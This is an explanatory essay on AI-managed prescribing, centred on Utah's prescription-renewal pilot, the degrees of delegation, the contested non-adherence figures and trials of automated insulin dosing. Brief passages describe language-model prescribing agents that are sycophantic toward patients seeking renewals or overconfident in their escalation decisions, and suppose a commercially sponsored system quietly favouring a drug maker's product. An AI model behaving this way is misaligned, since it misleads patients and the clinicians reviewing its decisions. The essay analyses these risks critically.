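# Automated prescribing and AI-managed treatment: the case for and against delegating clinical decisions

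## What is handed over when software prescribes

Automated prescribing is the use of software to make some or all of the decisions about a patient's medication. Older systems warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations or suggest treatments. Some newer ones interview the patient, assess whether a drug is still suitable and prepare the pharmacy order. The US state of Utah has been testing these since January 2026. In diabetes care, software already adjusts insulin doses by itself throughout the day, using a pump linked to a glucose sensor.

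A 61-year-old woman, for example, has taken lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, since her doctor prescribed it three years ago. She feels well, but the pharmacy has dispensed the last of the supply her doctor authorised. To keep taking the drug, she needs a renewal (Americans often say "refill"), which is a new authorisation to continue a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. A clinician here means a licensed human professional who treats patients. The renewal involves a series of decisions, even though it looks like paperwork.

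### The decisions behind one bottle of pills

Somebody had to diagnose her high blood pressure and look for its cause. According to AJMC's *Prevention, Early Intervention Highlighted in Updated High Blood Pressure Guidelines*, the 2025 US guideline calls for a urine test of kidney function in every such patient and wider use of a blood test for primary aldosteronism, a hormonal disorder that raises blood pressure and lowers potassium. The doctor then had to choose a drug. Frye's *From Guidelines to Practice* lists four first-line classes, and each has drawbacks; lisinopril's class can cause a hacking cough. The doctor also had to pick a dose and check that the drug was safe given her allergies, her kidney function and anything else she takes, including over-the-counter ibuprofen, which can make lisinopril less effective and strain the kidneys. Next, the doctor wrote the prescription and a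 pharmacist filled it. Since then somebody should have been monitoring her, and at some point somebody has to decide whether to change or stop the treatment.

Medical schools have taught much the same sequence since 1993, when the World Health Organization published a six-step model: define the problem, set the objective, check that the treatment suits this patient, start it, inform the patient, then monitor and perhaps stop. In *What should be updated in the WHO guide to good prescribing?*, Hartjes, Hendriksen and colleagues (2026) asked 26 teachers of prescribing from 20 countries about the model. The teachers wanted to keep the steps but make the sequence circular, with more attention to withdrawing drugs that no longer help. The woman's request shows why, because it comes at the monitoring step and the right answer may send her back to any of the earlier ones.

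A clinic can hand over each of these decisions without the others, and products exist that take on just one:

- For the choice of drug, Boston University's *New Healthcare AI Model Facilitates Personalized Medical Treatment of Hypertension* describes a model that recommends blood pressure drugs to clinicians from a patient's history and test records. Cleveland Clinic (2025) presents drug selection as one function of a platform, with patient education to follow.
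- For issuing the order, Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic in Utah, has a system that handles refills for stable patients and does not diagnose, start drugs or adjust doses, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*.
- For dispensing, Pharmacy Times' *Building the Autonomous Pharmacy* (2026) sets out a separate five-level scale of automation.
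- For monitoring, Emory Healthcare used a voice agent that telephoned patients for blood pressure readings. It reached 85% of them in ten weeks and passed high readings or chest pain to a nurse or medical assistant, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Emory Healthcare enlists AI agents for at-home cardiac care* reports.

Emory's calls are part of care management, the ongoing work of following patients, adjusting their treatment and deciding who gets extra support. Escalation means passing a case to a clinician, as the voice agent did with chest pain.

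The steps are harder to separate in practice than on paper because clinics have tied some of them together. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that physicians use the expiry of a prescription to get patients in for a visit and look at their other health problems. Automating only the renewal may unintentionally eliminate that check-up.

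### How much the software does alone

The American Psychiatric Association's *AI Prescribing Blog* (2026) uses "AI prescribing" both for systems that take part in a decision about medication and for systems that make it autonomously. Using one term for both obscures the most important difference, which is what a clinician still has to do before the drug reaches the patient.

At the lowest level of delegation, software warns the clinician. One trial in the systematic review *Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease* tested an alert about patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. The clinician could order an anticoagulant, open the guidelines, or decline and give a reason. Within 48 hours, 15.4% of patients in the alert group had a new anticoagulant order, compared with 7.7% of the other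 patients.

Some software goes beyond warnings and recommends a specific treatment. The LIGHT trial, whose protocol is titled *Effectiveness of a clinical decision support system for hypertension management*, randomised 94 primary care sites in China to either usual care or a program that proposes blood pressure treatment based on the patient's measured pressure and characteristics. The doctor can ignore the program's proposal. Warnings and recommendations are both decision support, meaning that the software advises and a clinician decides each case.

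In review before issue, the software prepares the finished order and acts only after a clinician approves it. The clinician can also block the order. Doctronic, the first company in Utah's programme, started at this stage under a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract in which the state agrees not to enforce named rules against a company during a supervised trial. It was still at this stage on 5 October 2026, according to iatroX's *Doctronic + Utah's AI Prescription Pilot (2026)*. The clinician makes the final decision, but reviewing a finished order differs from writing one and encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong.

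Another arrangement gives the clinician a veto instead of requiring approval. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes daGOAT, an algorithm that analysed laboratory data and prescribed an immunosuppressant after transplants, subject to a physician's veto. If a busy clinician does nothing, a drug that would wait under an approval rule may go ahead under a veto.

In the next arrangement, review after issue, software issues the prescription and a clinician checks it afterwards. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) provides for this as a later stage, in which renewals go straight to the pharmacy and physicians review them afterwards, at first all of them and eventually a monthly sample of 5–10%. These reviews produce an agreement rate, the share of cases in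 which the clinician's judgement matches the system's. They can expose a recurring fault, but a patient may have been taking the pills for weeks before a clinician reviews the case. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) likens the human reviewer to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office.

At the top level, software acts alone within limits. An insulin pump raises and lowers the dose between set bounds without anyone reviewing each change. For prescriptions, the most important limit is usually the formulary, the list of drugs a system may handle. Doctronic's formulary began with 192 entries, including lisinopril. Utah has since removed two drugs, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause them.

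From here on, autonomous prescribing means the two highest levels of automation, where software issues the prescription and no clinician approves that case beforehand. Little of it exists for blood pressure. PHTI, a US institute that assesses health technology, uses a four-level scale in *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026). Most products sit at the two lower levels, where a clinician makes or approves every change. At the third level, software tells patients to change their dose and clinicians step in only if a reading crosses a safety threshold. PHTI described this level as "limited in practice" and considered the fourth, which has no oversight, hypothetical.

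### Rules, controllers and language-model agents

How far to trust a system at a given level depends partly on how it gets from the patient's data to an answer.

The simplest systems apply fixed rules. A rule for the woman on lisinopril might block renewal if her last kidney test is more than a year old. The same inputs always give the same answer, and a pharmacist can read all the rules before anyone switches the system on. The weakness is that the system ignores anything the rules leave out. If it has no field for over-the-counter medicines, it will not consider her ibuprofen. Some systems replace the handwritten rules with a formula learned from past patients' records. The formula is harder to read, but it still takes in patient data and returns a recommendation.

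A feedback controller measures, compares the measurement with a target, adjusts the dose and measures again. In its most basic form:

new dose = old dose + *k* × (measured value − target)

The constant *k*, the gain, sets how strongly the controller reacts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient takes 5 mg a day of amlodipine, another blood pressure drug. The target is 130, the reading is 150 and *k* is 0.25 mg per point. The controller adds 5 mg, raising the dose to 10 mg, the usual maximum. But amlodipine takes about a week of daily doses to build up fully in the blood. If the controller runs again the next morning and the reading is still 148, it adds another 4.5 mg, and it will keep adding more until the pressure falls much too far. So a controller needs a maximum dose and a waiting time between changes that suits the drug. The same problem arises with insulin pumps over minutes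 and hours, and their programs allow for insulin still working in the body.

Language-model agents are the newest kind. A language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text that can hold a conversation; as an agent, it can also call other software. Doctronic's proposal, attached to its agreement with Utah, describes how its system handles a renewal. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label on the bottle, and image recognition reads the drug and dose. The system then queries Surescripts, a national network for electronic prescriptions, and escalates the case if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. Next, it interviews the patient in eight parts: the drug and dose, the reason for taking it, whether it works, side effects, other medicines and supplements, recent illness and overdue laboratory tests, allergies, and symptoms. After the interview, it compares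 the answers with clinical guidelines and either sends the renewal on or escalates the case.

An agent of this kind can find out about the ibuprofen because it can ask an open question and understand a rambling reply. But nobody can predict its behaviour from a set of rules, and much then depends on whether it escalates the right cases. If it escalates whenever its confidence drops below a threshold, the threshold is only as good as the agent's calibration, the match between its stated confidence and how often it is right. Suppose it issues 1,000 renewals at a stated confidence of 95%. About 50 are wrong if it is well calibrated, but if it is right only 85% of the time, about 150 are wrong and the threshold stops none of them. LaRocco and colleagues warn that language models tend to be overconfident in this way.

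Developers can combine these kinds. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* requires any future system for new prescriptions to have "deterministic, rules-based guardrails". An acne system already in the programme, for instance, must block or escalate the case of anyone who is pregnant or under 18, regardless of the rest of the assessment.

### Renewal, titration and initial prescription

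The woman is requesting a renewal. Had her blood pressure been too high, she might have needed titration, a step-by-step change of dose guided by measurements. Three years ago she needed an initial prescription, the first order for a drug for a given patient and condition. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez, 2026) proposes that human review should increase with the severity and irreversibility of possible harm and the complexity of monitoring. By that standard, the three acts seem to call for quite different levels of review.

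An initial prescription needs the most information: a diagnosis, test results, the patient's other conditions, and a comparison with every drug the clinician might have chosen instead. Some of the information isn't available yet, because nobody knows how this patient will react. The patient can stop taking the drug, but stopping does not undo a severe allergic reaction. Frye's summary of the guideline includes a reassessment after two to four weeks, which will show whether blood pressure is falling. But a wrong diagnosis can go unnoticed for years, because the pills may lower the pressure while a hormonal disorder that is causing it continues.

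Titration starts from a settled diagnosis and drug. It needs a reliable measurement, a target and some assurance that the patient takes the pills, since a high reading is no reason to raise the dose if the patient has been skipping them. The steps are small and the next one can usually reverse the last, although a faint or a severe drop in blood sugar can do lasting damage before then. The main advantage of titration is that measurements show the effect of each change. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues include insulin among the drugs that AI should not start, stop or substantially modify on its own, yet pumps adjust it continually, which is defensible because a sensor takes a reading every few minutes. Blood pressure titration is slower. In MedCity News' *We're Close to Clinical AI with No Human in the Loop* (2026), Paul Testa, the chief health informatics officer at NYU Langone Health, says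 that patients can take six to nine months to reach their target, largely because each adjustment requires another round with the clinic. NYU's software assistant for home blood pressure monitoring still leaves titration to a human.

Renewing a prescription appears to be the least demanding task to delegate. A clinician has already made the diagnosis, chosen the drug and confirmed that the patient tolerates it, which is why Saag, in *AI Prescribing Has Entered the Chat*, considers refills a rational place to start. The system has to find out whether anything has changed. Pharmacy Times' *AI Prescription Refills Spark Debate Over Safety, Oversight, and the Future* (2026) lists the usual things to check: kidney function, newly prescribed drugs, side effects and the course of the disease. Under Doctronic's terms, a mistaken renewal prolongs the existing treatment by 30, 60 or 90 days, while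 a mistaken refusal can leave the patient without a drug she needs.

The renewal, though, has the worst feedback. A controller that sets a wrong dose gets a bad reading. If the woman's kidneys have been failing slowly while her blood pressure stays normal, a mistaken renewal produces no signal until somebody orders a blood test. The low risk of renewals therefore depends more on the formulary and up-to-date tests than on the act of renewing.

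### What the different kinds of evidence can answer

No single kind of study can settle which of these decisions to hand over. Argument can identify what people disagree about and which facts would change their minds. A randomised trial can show whether patients do better with the software than with the care they would otherwise have received. Participants in PHTI's workshop insisted on judging software against care as it really is, and in the United States only one in four adults with high blood pressure has it under control. Researchers can use past patient records to find a treatment policy that might work better, before anyone has tried it. Simulated cases test what a system is capable of, and experiments on reviewers test how many of its errors a clinician catches. Surveys measure what clinicians and patients would accept. The law determines who may prescribe and who is liable for harm.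 Pilots show how a system behaves among real patients and pharmacies, though often without a control group. A recorded failure proves that a certain harm can happen, but not how often it does.

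## The arguments for and against delegation

The usual argument for letting software prescribe starts with patients who run out of pills before they can reach anyone who may authorise more. Some of them stop taking the drug, some of those come to harm, and software could have issued the renewal in minutes. The argument works only if each of these claims is true and the software prevents more harm than its own mistakes cause.

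### Patients who run out

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, writes in a *JAMA Health Forum* commentary on Utah's pilot that many patients face physical or cost barriers to seeing a physician for a prescription renewal. She expects rural clinician shortages and cuts to public health insurance to worsen these barriers. In a memorandum on Doctronic's pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) says that new patients in the state may wait weeks or months for an appointment, and cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. PHTI makes a similar case nationally, calling AI a critical tool for filling gaps in the workforce.

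It is much less clear how many patients stop their drugs because of these delays. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Paper: Autonomous AI-based drug prescribing rife with potential problems* describes an article by Gerke, Parikh and Cohen in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They argue that patients also stop because of side effects, cost, complicated regimens and poor understanding of the treatment, which automated renewal cannot fix by itself. Neiman, Ruppar and colleagues (2017) report in *CDC Grand Rounds* that Americans never fill about one in five new prescriptions and take about half of the rest incorrectly. In both cases the patient already has a valid prescription. Even Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle, in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription,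 and that figure includes patients who cannot afford the drug.

The argument works well for a smaller group of people who tolerate a drug, can pay for it, want to keep taking it and lack only the authorisation. Gerke and colleagues accept that automated refill programmes have meaningfully raised adherence to drugs for blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, in an excerpt reproduced in *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah* on the medical blog Guts and Growth. But patients without a regular doctor, who gain most from easy renewals, also have nobody checking their kidneys and blood pressure.

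### Where the figures on non-adherence come from

Advocates often say the problem causes 125,000 US deaths and costs $100–300 billion a year. The Utah office cited both figures in its memorandum and argued that any safety analysis must count the harm that better access would prevent. The principle is sound, but neither figure measures that harm.

Katrina Firlik, a neurosurgeon who founded a company to improve adherence, looked for the source of the figure of 125,000 deaths while preparing a pitch to investors in 2009. In KevinMD's *The unstoppable momentum of a medical fact with no source* (2022), she describes following one secondary citation to another until she reached a volume of national death statistics from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The volume did not mention non-adherence, which is not an allowed cause of death on a US death certificate. She put the number on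 her slide anyway, partly because her competitors and respected journals were using it.

The number is older than that volume, which came out in 2002. *Packaging an Rx for noncompliance* (1995), published in Packaging World that May, attributed it to the Healthcare Compliance Packaging Council, a trade group for packaging that helps people keep track of their pills. The council applied it only to people who did not take their heart medicine. In an old Utah newspaper article, *Noncompliance may cause death or injury*, Stuart attributes the figure of 125,000 deaths to the National Council on Patient Information and Education. That version covers all medicines, and Stuart's explanation of the deaths includes mixing drugs and taking the wrong dose. Harvard Health's *Heart medications help only if you take them* (2012) printed the death and dollar figures side by side. The total has stayed the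 same for three decades, while the description of who is included has changed. Firlik suspects that the real toll is higher, and she may be right, but nobody can check without a method.

The dollar figure comes from a model, but it measures something broader. *Cost of Prescription Drug–Related Morbidity and Mortality* (Watanabe, McInnis and Hirsch, 2018) describes the model's history. The model follows patients from a doctor's visit to one of several outcomes: the treatment works, it fails, it causes a new medical problem, or it fails and causes a new problem. Bad outcomes lead to further costs, such as another visit or a hospital stay. The model produced totals of $76.6 billion in 1995, $177.4 billion in 2000 and $290 billion in 2008. Its probabilities came from expert opinion, and every later update kept them. Watanabe and colleagues screened 90 articles for a better source but did not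 find one.

They also say that other authors have "widely misdescribed" the $290 billion as the cost of non-adherence. The figure covers all the ways drug treatment goes wrong, including poor choice of drug, doses that are too high or too low, interactions, and drugs the patient never needed. Careless renewals would make several of these problems worse, so part of the total counts against easy renewal.

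The distinction was lost as the figure was repeated. A 2012 review in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* repeated a range of $100–289 billion for non-adherence without analysing it, as Pharmacy Times' *What is the true cost of medication nonadherence* points out. A more recent review, *Clinical and economic consequences of medication nonadherence*, gives $100–300 billion as the cost of adverse drug events and attributes a third of it to non-adherence, which would be roughly $33–100 billion.

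Better figures on non-adherence would still not measure the benefit of faster renewals. The burden of non-adherence includes everyone who forgets pills, dislikes them or cannot pay for them, and a renewal helps only those whose authorisation ran out. Some of the excess illness would also remain even if people took their drugs. *The Benefits and Risks of Adherence to Medical Therapy*, by Scialli, Saavedra and Fugh-Berman, describes a "healthy adherer" effect, in which people who take their pills reliably tend to look after themselves in other ways too. A 2006 analysis of eight placebo-controlled trials found 44% lower mortality among patients who took their *placebo* faithfully than among those who did not. The placebo cannot have caused that difference, so a simple comparison of adherent and non-adherent patients exaggerates the drug's effect.

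Some drugs also do more harm than good. The same analysis covered trials in which drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, a class that includes flecainide, proved harmful. In those trials, patients who took the drugs faithfully had nearly three times the odds of dying compared with those who did not, though the estimate is imprecise.

### Compared with what?

Critics object that Doctronic's system may approve a renewal without seeing the patient's full medical record. The Utah office replies that people routinely approve renewals that way. In many primary care practices, it says, requests go into a queue and a covering clinician approves them with little individual review of recent tests. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met. Most US states let pharmacists supply an emergency refill when they cannot reach the prescriber, and in Utah they can do so from the pharmacy's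 own records. Requiring complete records from Doctronic would hold it to a standard that several existing channels do not meet.

According to the comparator argument, software should be judged against the care that patients would otherwise have received. This is hard to fault as reasoning about patients' welfare. If a covering doctor would have approved the 61-year-old woman's lisinopril after a glance at the screen, comparing the software with a careful half-hour consultation does not show whether it leaves her worse off.

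Hardly anyone knows what ordinary practice is like. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concedes that "precise national data on per-renewal review depth are limited". Other evidence is anecdotal. In *Community pharmacists' views on the implementation of a national electronic prescription transfer*, a survey about a European prescription system, several pharmacists wrote that they suspected receptionists of sending repeat prescriptions that no doctor had seen. One asked whether surgeries were "just copying and pasting and pressing send". These comments express worries, and they come from pharmacists who were annoyed enough to write them.

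The office also makes the larger concession that neither a pharmacy record nor a single chat reliably shows what has changed since last year. Old results matter most in chronic disease because treatment depends on those changes. Emergency doctors may lack the patient's records too, but they can examine the patient and usually prescribe short courses, and a local pharmacist may remember the patient.

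Some people accept the comparison but want software to meet a higher standard. Good Morning America reported that Fihn, a University of Washington professor and an editor at *JAMA Network Open*, drew a parallel with self-driving cars, which people hold to a higher standard than human drivers. The public may well expect the same of prescribing software, and there is also an argument for requiring it. A state that approves software because it matches today's rushed renewals may be stuck with that standard for a long time.

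The argument for comparing software with current care also tends to leave out other reforms. Mello notes that pharmacists generally cannot renew prescriptions, and a legislature could change that. Watanabe and colleagues want more clinical pharmacists managing medication alongside doctors. Software that improves on a neglected queue of renewal requests might not do better than a pharmacist with the authority to handle them. The argument rebuts the demand that software be perfect, but establishing that software is as safe as current care requires measuring the safety of both.

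### Consistency and clinicians' time

Doctors differ in what they prescribe, and the same doctor can prescribe differently from one day to the next. *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription* attributes this to biases, mental shortcuts and the limited number of facts a person can consider at once, and suggests that AI could help doctors consider more facts. Software also doesn't tire over the course of a clinic, as doctors do.

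But consistency is only useful when the answer is right, and language models are less consistent than the fixed rules that people making this argument often have in mind. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) lists their known weaknesses as making things up, sycophancy (agreeing with users too readily), brittleness and unpredictable variation. Sycophancy is a particular worry for renewals because nearly every patient who requests one wants it approved. Consistency is therefore a stronger argument for a rules-based system, or for an agent whose final decision has to pass fixed rules, than for a language model alone.

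The arguments about price and opening hours are easier to accept. A website is available outside clinic hours, and Doctronic's executives expect the fee to fall and perhaps become part of insurance or a low-cost annual membership, according to Medical Economics (2026).

Delegation might also free up time for harder cases. Mello describes renewal requests by email as unpaid work on top of an already crushing administrative load, and even Bressman, who is wary of Utah's approach, thinks refills are well suited to automation. The state's Department of Commerce says renewals make up about 80% of all medication activity, but they take up a smaller share of clinicians' working time, since a renewal may take seconds and a new diagnosis an hour.

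The time saved also depends on how much checking remains. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues, three hospital pharmacists in Costa Rica, warn that if pharmacists have to verify a growing number of AI recommendations, the technology may add to their workload. A clinic saves the most time when its clinicians stop reviewing each case. Advocates who promise both careful review of every prescription and large time savings need to explain how reviewers will work so fast. A clinic that does save time may use it for more appointments of the same length, which would improve access but do little for patients with complicated conditions.

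### What the software cannot see

A pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient has collected. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists what a full medical record may add, including kidney and liver tests, a slowing pulse, a new pregnancy, an allergic reaction after a single dose, or a hospital letter stopping a drug that the pharmacy record still shows as active. Interviewing the patient can recover some of this information, but patients do not know their creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, and their answers about pills are unreliable. Scialli and colleagues cite a Cleveland Clinic study in which about half the patients said they had followed their instructions although their blood levels suggested otherwise.

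The office's main defence is the formulary, which it says excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the rest of its own memorandum weakens this defence. The office writes there that kidney function is relevant to some blood pressure drugs and to metformin, a common diabetes drug. It also proposes that patients have recent blood tests on file for several drugs that were already on the list, including the blood thinner apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone.

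The objection is a good reason not to renew these drugs without tests, but it doesn't establish that a human has to make the decision. A covering doctor without a kidney result is no better placed to decide than software without one, and software that has the result and a rule for acting on it may do better than a doctor who never opens the file.

A related objection is that automating renewals removes a reason for someone to look at the patient. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports Mello's view that without the visit, patients lose a crucial chance for preventive care. Gerke and colleagues worry that if renewals continue with no end date, patients on many drugs may never discuss dropping some of them.

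Automated renewal removes a visit if the woman's doctor uses the expiry date to bring her in for an annual check, but not if the clinic already approves requests from a queue. Yet withholding a blood pressure drug is a harsh way to make people attend, and it is hardest on those who can't. For the riskier drugs, the Utah office suggests letting software handle early renewals and requiring a doctor's visit at around 90 days. That preserves the check-up, but a patient who cannot get an appointment in that time will again be unable to renew her prescription.

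### The patient's own preferences

Two people with the same blood pressure can reasonably want different treatments. One might accept a cough to lower the risk of a stroke, while another would rather try a different drug or lose weight first. In shared decision-making, as Scialli and colleagues describe it, the patient chooses after learning the risks and benefits of the treatment and its alternatives. They treat missed pills as feedback on the treatment. A patient who stops may have found the drug too expensive, felt worse on it, or doubted that it was working, and each of these is a reason to discuss changing the treatment instead of just sending more pills.

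Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues cite patient preferences as one reason against letting AI prescribe alone. They write that a prescription can follow the guidelines and make pharmacological sense but still be one that a particular patient can't afford or can't take.

Software can ask about all of this, however, and it has more time to listen than most doctors. To meet the objection, somebody has to ask and be able to act on the answer, and a renewal system can only renew, refuse or escalate. If the woman mentions that her cough keeps her awake, the system has to escalate because it cannot offer another class of drug. A system that issues initial prescriptions has a harder job because it must present the alternatives fairly, and its developers may have decided in advance how to weigh a nagging cough against a small reduction in the risk of stroke. The objection is therefore much stronger for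 initial prescriptions than for renewals of a drug the patient likes.

### One fault, many patients

Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues warn that apparently small weaknesses may become clinically important "when repeated at scale". One reason is that a fault in a single system can affect all its patients at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 patients each have a 3% chance of a wrong renewal. If many clinicians make these mistakes independently, the total will almost always fall between 250 and 350. If one system handles all 10,000 patients and has a 3% chance of a fault that affects everybody, the average is still 300, but the total will usually be zero and occasionally 10,000.

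Errors that occur together like this are correlated. The example is extreme, and a real fault is more likely to affect everyone on one drug, perhaps because a software update changed how the system reads a label. Doctors' errors are not fully independent either, since thousands of them can follow the same bad guideline.

The best reply to the concern about correlated error is that a developer can correct a shared fault for every future renewal in an afternoon, while changing the habits of thousands of doctors takes years. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and sampling may be slow to find it. Suppose the system issues 2,000 renewals a month, ten of them for the affected drug, and physicians review a random 5%. The chance that they see none of the ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Reviewing a minimum number of renewals for each drug would help a good deal. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues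 also want hospitals to record which version of a system is running, check the effects of each update and give pharmacists the power to halt a function. Correlated error is a strong argument for these precautions, but it rules out delegation only where nobody is willing to take them.

### Commercial influence and wider permissions

Drug companies lose money when patients stop refilling prescriptions. Scialli and colleagues quote an industry estimate of $250 billion a year in lost US revenue, and another industry article calling adherence "pharma's new golden goose". One of these colleagues, Adriane Fugh-Berman, is a paid expert witness for plaintiffs in lawsuits over drug marketing, so the group is not neutral, but the companies' financial interest is clear.

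If a drug maker owned or sponsored a prescribing system, the system could favour the company's drug without saying anything obviously false, for example by listing it first or describing a rival's side effects in more detail. Renewals leave less room for this because a clinician has already chosen the drug. But a company that earns a fee for each renewal, and has to pay a doctor whenever its software escalates a request, has a financial incentive to have the software approve it.

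Drug companies also market to human prescribers, and software is in one way easier to test for bias. An auditor can submit the same invented patient a thousand times, change one detail and see whether the recommended brand changes. This reply is strong only if outsiders have access to the system. Scialli and colleagues document a motive for biasing prescribing software but no case of it, so for now the argument justifies disclosure and audits more than a ban.

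The worry about widening permissions is better supported. Mello ends her commentary by comparing the pilot to a camel's nose in a tent. TechTarget reports that she also warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted product without facing the same scrutiny again. In an interview with Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), Pavelle said that the company was preparing to expand to other states and that drugs for strep throat and recurrent urinary infections might also suit the software. By October 2026 Utah's programme had already gone beyond renewals to include a system that issues initial prescriptions.

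A slippery-slope argument has to explain why people will not stop halfway, since permissions can also shrink, as they did when Utah took flecainide off the list. Bressman's explanation is that companies set their own benchmarks, persuade regulators that these are adequate, deploy the product and promise to study it later. A year of renewals without problems can then look like evidence for the next step, even though renewals do not test whether a system can diagnose. Bressman would rather license AI somewhat as states license doctors, requiring it to meet common standards before deployment. The argument does not show that renewals are a mistake, only that each new task needs its own evidence, preferably from somebody other than the vendor. Stanford Health Policy reports that Utah had no plans for an independent evaluation.

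### A break-even example

Mello and the Costa Rican pharmacists share many of these concerns but reach different conclusions. Mello thinks the Utah pilot "deserves thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand", provided there is strong oversight and clear accountability for errors. The pharmacists would let AI summarise medication histories or spot missing tests, but want a pharmacist and a prescriber to approve every decision to start, adjust or stop a drug. They describe their framework as a proposal not yet tested in practice. The two positions differ partly over quantities, which a small calculation can identify.

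Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 patients switch from ordinary prescription renewals to software. Faster service prevents a lapse in treatment for 5% of them, or 500 people. If 1% of lapses cause serious harm, the software prevents 5 serious harms. It also makes some wrong renewals that ordinary practice would have caught. If these affect 2% of patients, or 200 people, and 2% of those people are seriously harmed, the software causes 4 serious harms, one fewer than it prevents. If they affect 3% of patients, it causes 6, one more than it prevents.

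In general, the software does more good than harm when:

lapses avoided × harm per lapse > extra wrong renewals × harm per wrong renewal

With these numbers, the break-even point is 2.5% extra wrong renewals, but small changes in the assumptions can shift it. If the healthy adherer effect means that lapses cause harm only half as often as assumed, the software prevents 2.5 harms instead of 5, and a 2% error rate causes more harm than it prevents. If the software catches more mistakes than a hurried clinician does, it reduces harm from both lapses and wrong renewals. The calculation also gives all serious harms equal weight, although a stroke is worse than most falls.

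Researchers have measured parts of this. Studies of conventional refill programmes show that easier supply can raise adherence, which helps estimate the lapses avoided, but in those programmes an AI agent did not decide whether to continue treatment. Utah says it is tracking adherence and refill timeliness in the pilot. Many studies of people who do and don't take their drugs help estimate the harm per lapse, but most are open to the healthy adherer problem. Estimating the extra wrong renewals requires error rates for both the software and ordinary practice. Utah has measured how often reviewing physicians agree with the software, but this doesn't give an error rate because both can be wrong together, and the state has found little data on ordinary practice. Nobody seems to have measured how often a wrong renewal injures someone.

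A randomised trial could compare harms among patients assigned to software with harms among those assigned to ordinary renewals, without estimating the four quantities separately. But if ordinary renewals led to 10 serious harms per 10,000 patients, detecting a difference of one per 10,000 would require more than a million people in each group. Realistic trials will have to measure more common outcomes, such as missed doses, wrong renewals and blood pressure.

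## Randomised trials of automatic dosing and AI-issued prescriptions

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to software or to other care, so that the groups differ only by luck at the start, and then compare how the groups fare. Insulin dosing suits this method unusually well because glucose changes within hours and a sensor can record it day and night. Thousands of patients also already leave insulin dosing to software for most of the day.

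People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and have to take it for life. In type 2 diabetes the body responds poorly to insulin, and some patients eventually need injections too. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, while too much can cause confusion, seizures or death within hours.

### How an insulin loop works

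An automated system joins a glucose sensor, a control program and a pump. In Control-IQ, a widely used example, a predictive "treat to range" program runs inside a Tandem pump and takes its readings from a Dexcom sensor, according to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*. Every few minutes a system of this kind goes through the same steps:

1. The sensor, a thin filament under the skin, estimates the glucose level.
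2. The program predicts where glucose is heading, often about half an hour ahead, from the recent readings and the insulin already delivered.
3. It compares the prediction with a target and calculates a dose.
4. It applies safety limits. It subtracts insulin that is still working, caps the dose, and suspends delivery if it predicts a low.
5. The pump delivers the insulin through a small tube called an infusion set, and the next reading starts the cycle again.

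Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient's glucose is 200 mg/dL an hour after lunch and rising by 1 point a minute. The program predicts 230 in half an hour. The target is 110, one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 40 points, and 1.5 units from lunch have yet to act. As a margin for error, the program gives only 60% of the correction it calculates:

dose = 0.6 × [(predicted glucose − target) ÷ 40 − insulin still working]

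That comes to 0.6 × [(230 − 110) ÷ 40 − 1.5], or 0.9 units. Together with the lunchtime insulin, this should bring the patient's glucose down to about 134. If the program had ignored the lunchtime insulin and given the full 3 units, 4.5 units would have been active, enough to lower the patient's glucose from 230 to 50, which is dangerously low.

An insulin pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered. After an overdose, it can only stop delivery and sound an alarm while the patient eats something sugary. Designers therefore make dosing programs slow to add insulin and quick to suspend it.

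Most systems are hybrids that adjust background insulin and make corrections automatically, but the patient still counts and enters the carbohydrate in each meal. *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) tested a device that leaves the patient much less to do. It needs only the patient's body weight to start. At mealtimes the patient enters only whether the meal is usual, larger or smaller, and the device gives about 75% of its estimated dose at once. Patients can shift the glucose target by 10 points but cannot change any dose. If the sensor signal drops out, the device continues with the background rates it has already learned for that patient.

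The device's dose cap had a drawback as well as a benefit. Two children in the trial had long spells of high glucose while the device was giving the most insulin its program allowed, and clinicians prescribed a separate long-acting insulin to make up the difference.

### What the insulin trials found

Researchers usually report time in range, the share of the day that a patient's glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months. The usual goal for HbA1c is below 7%. Researchers also count severe lows, in which the patient needs another person's help.

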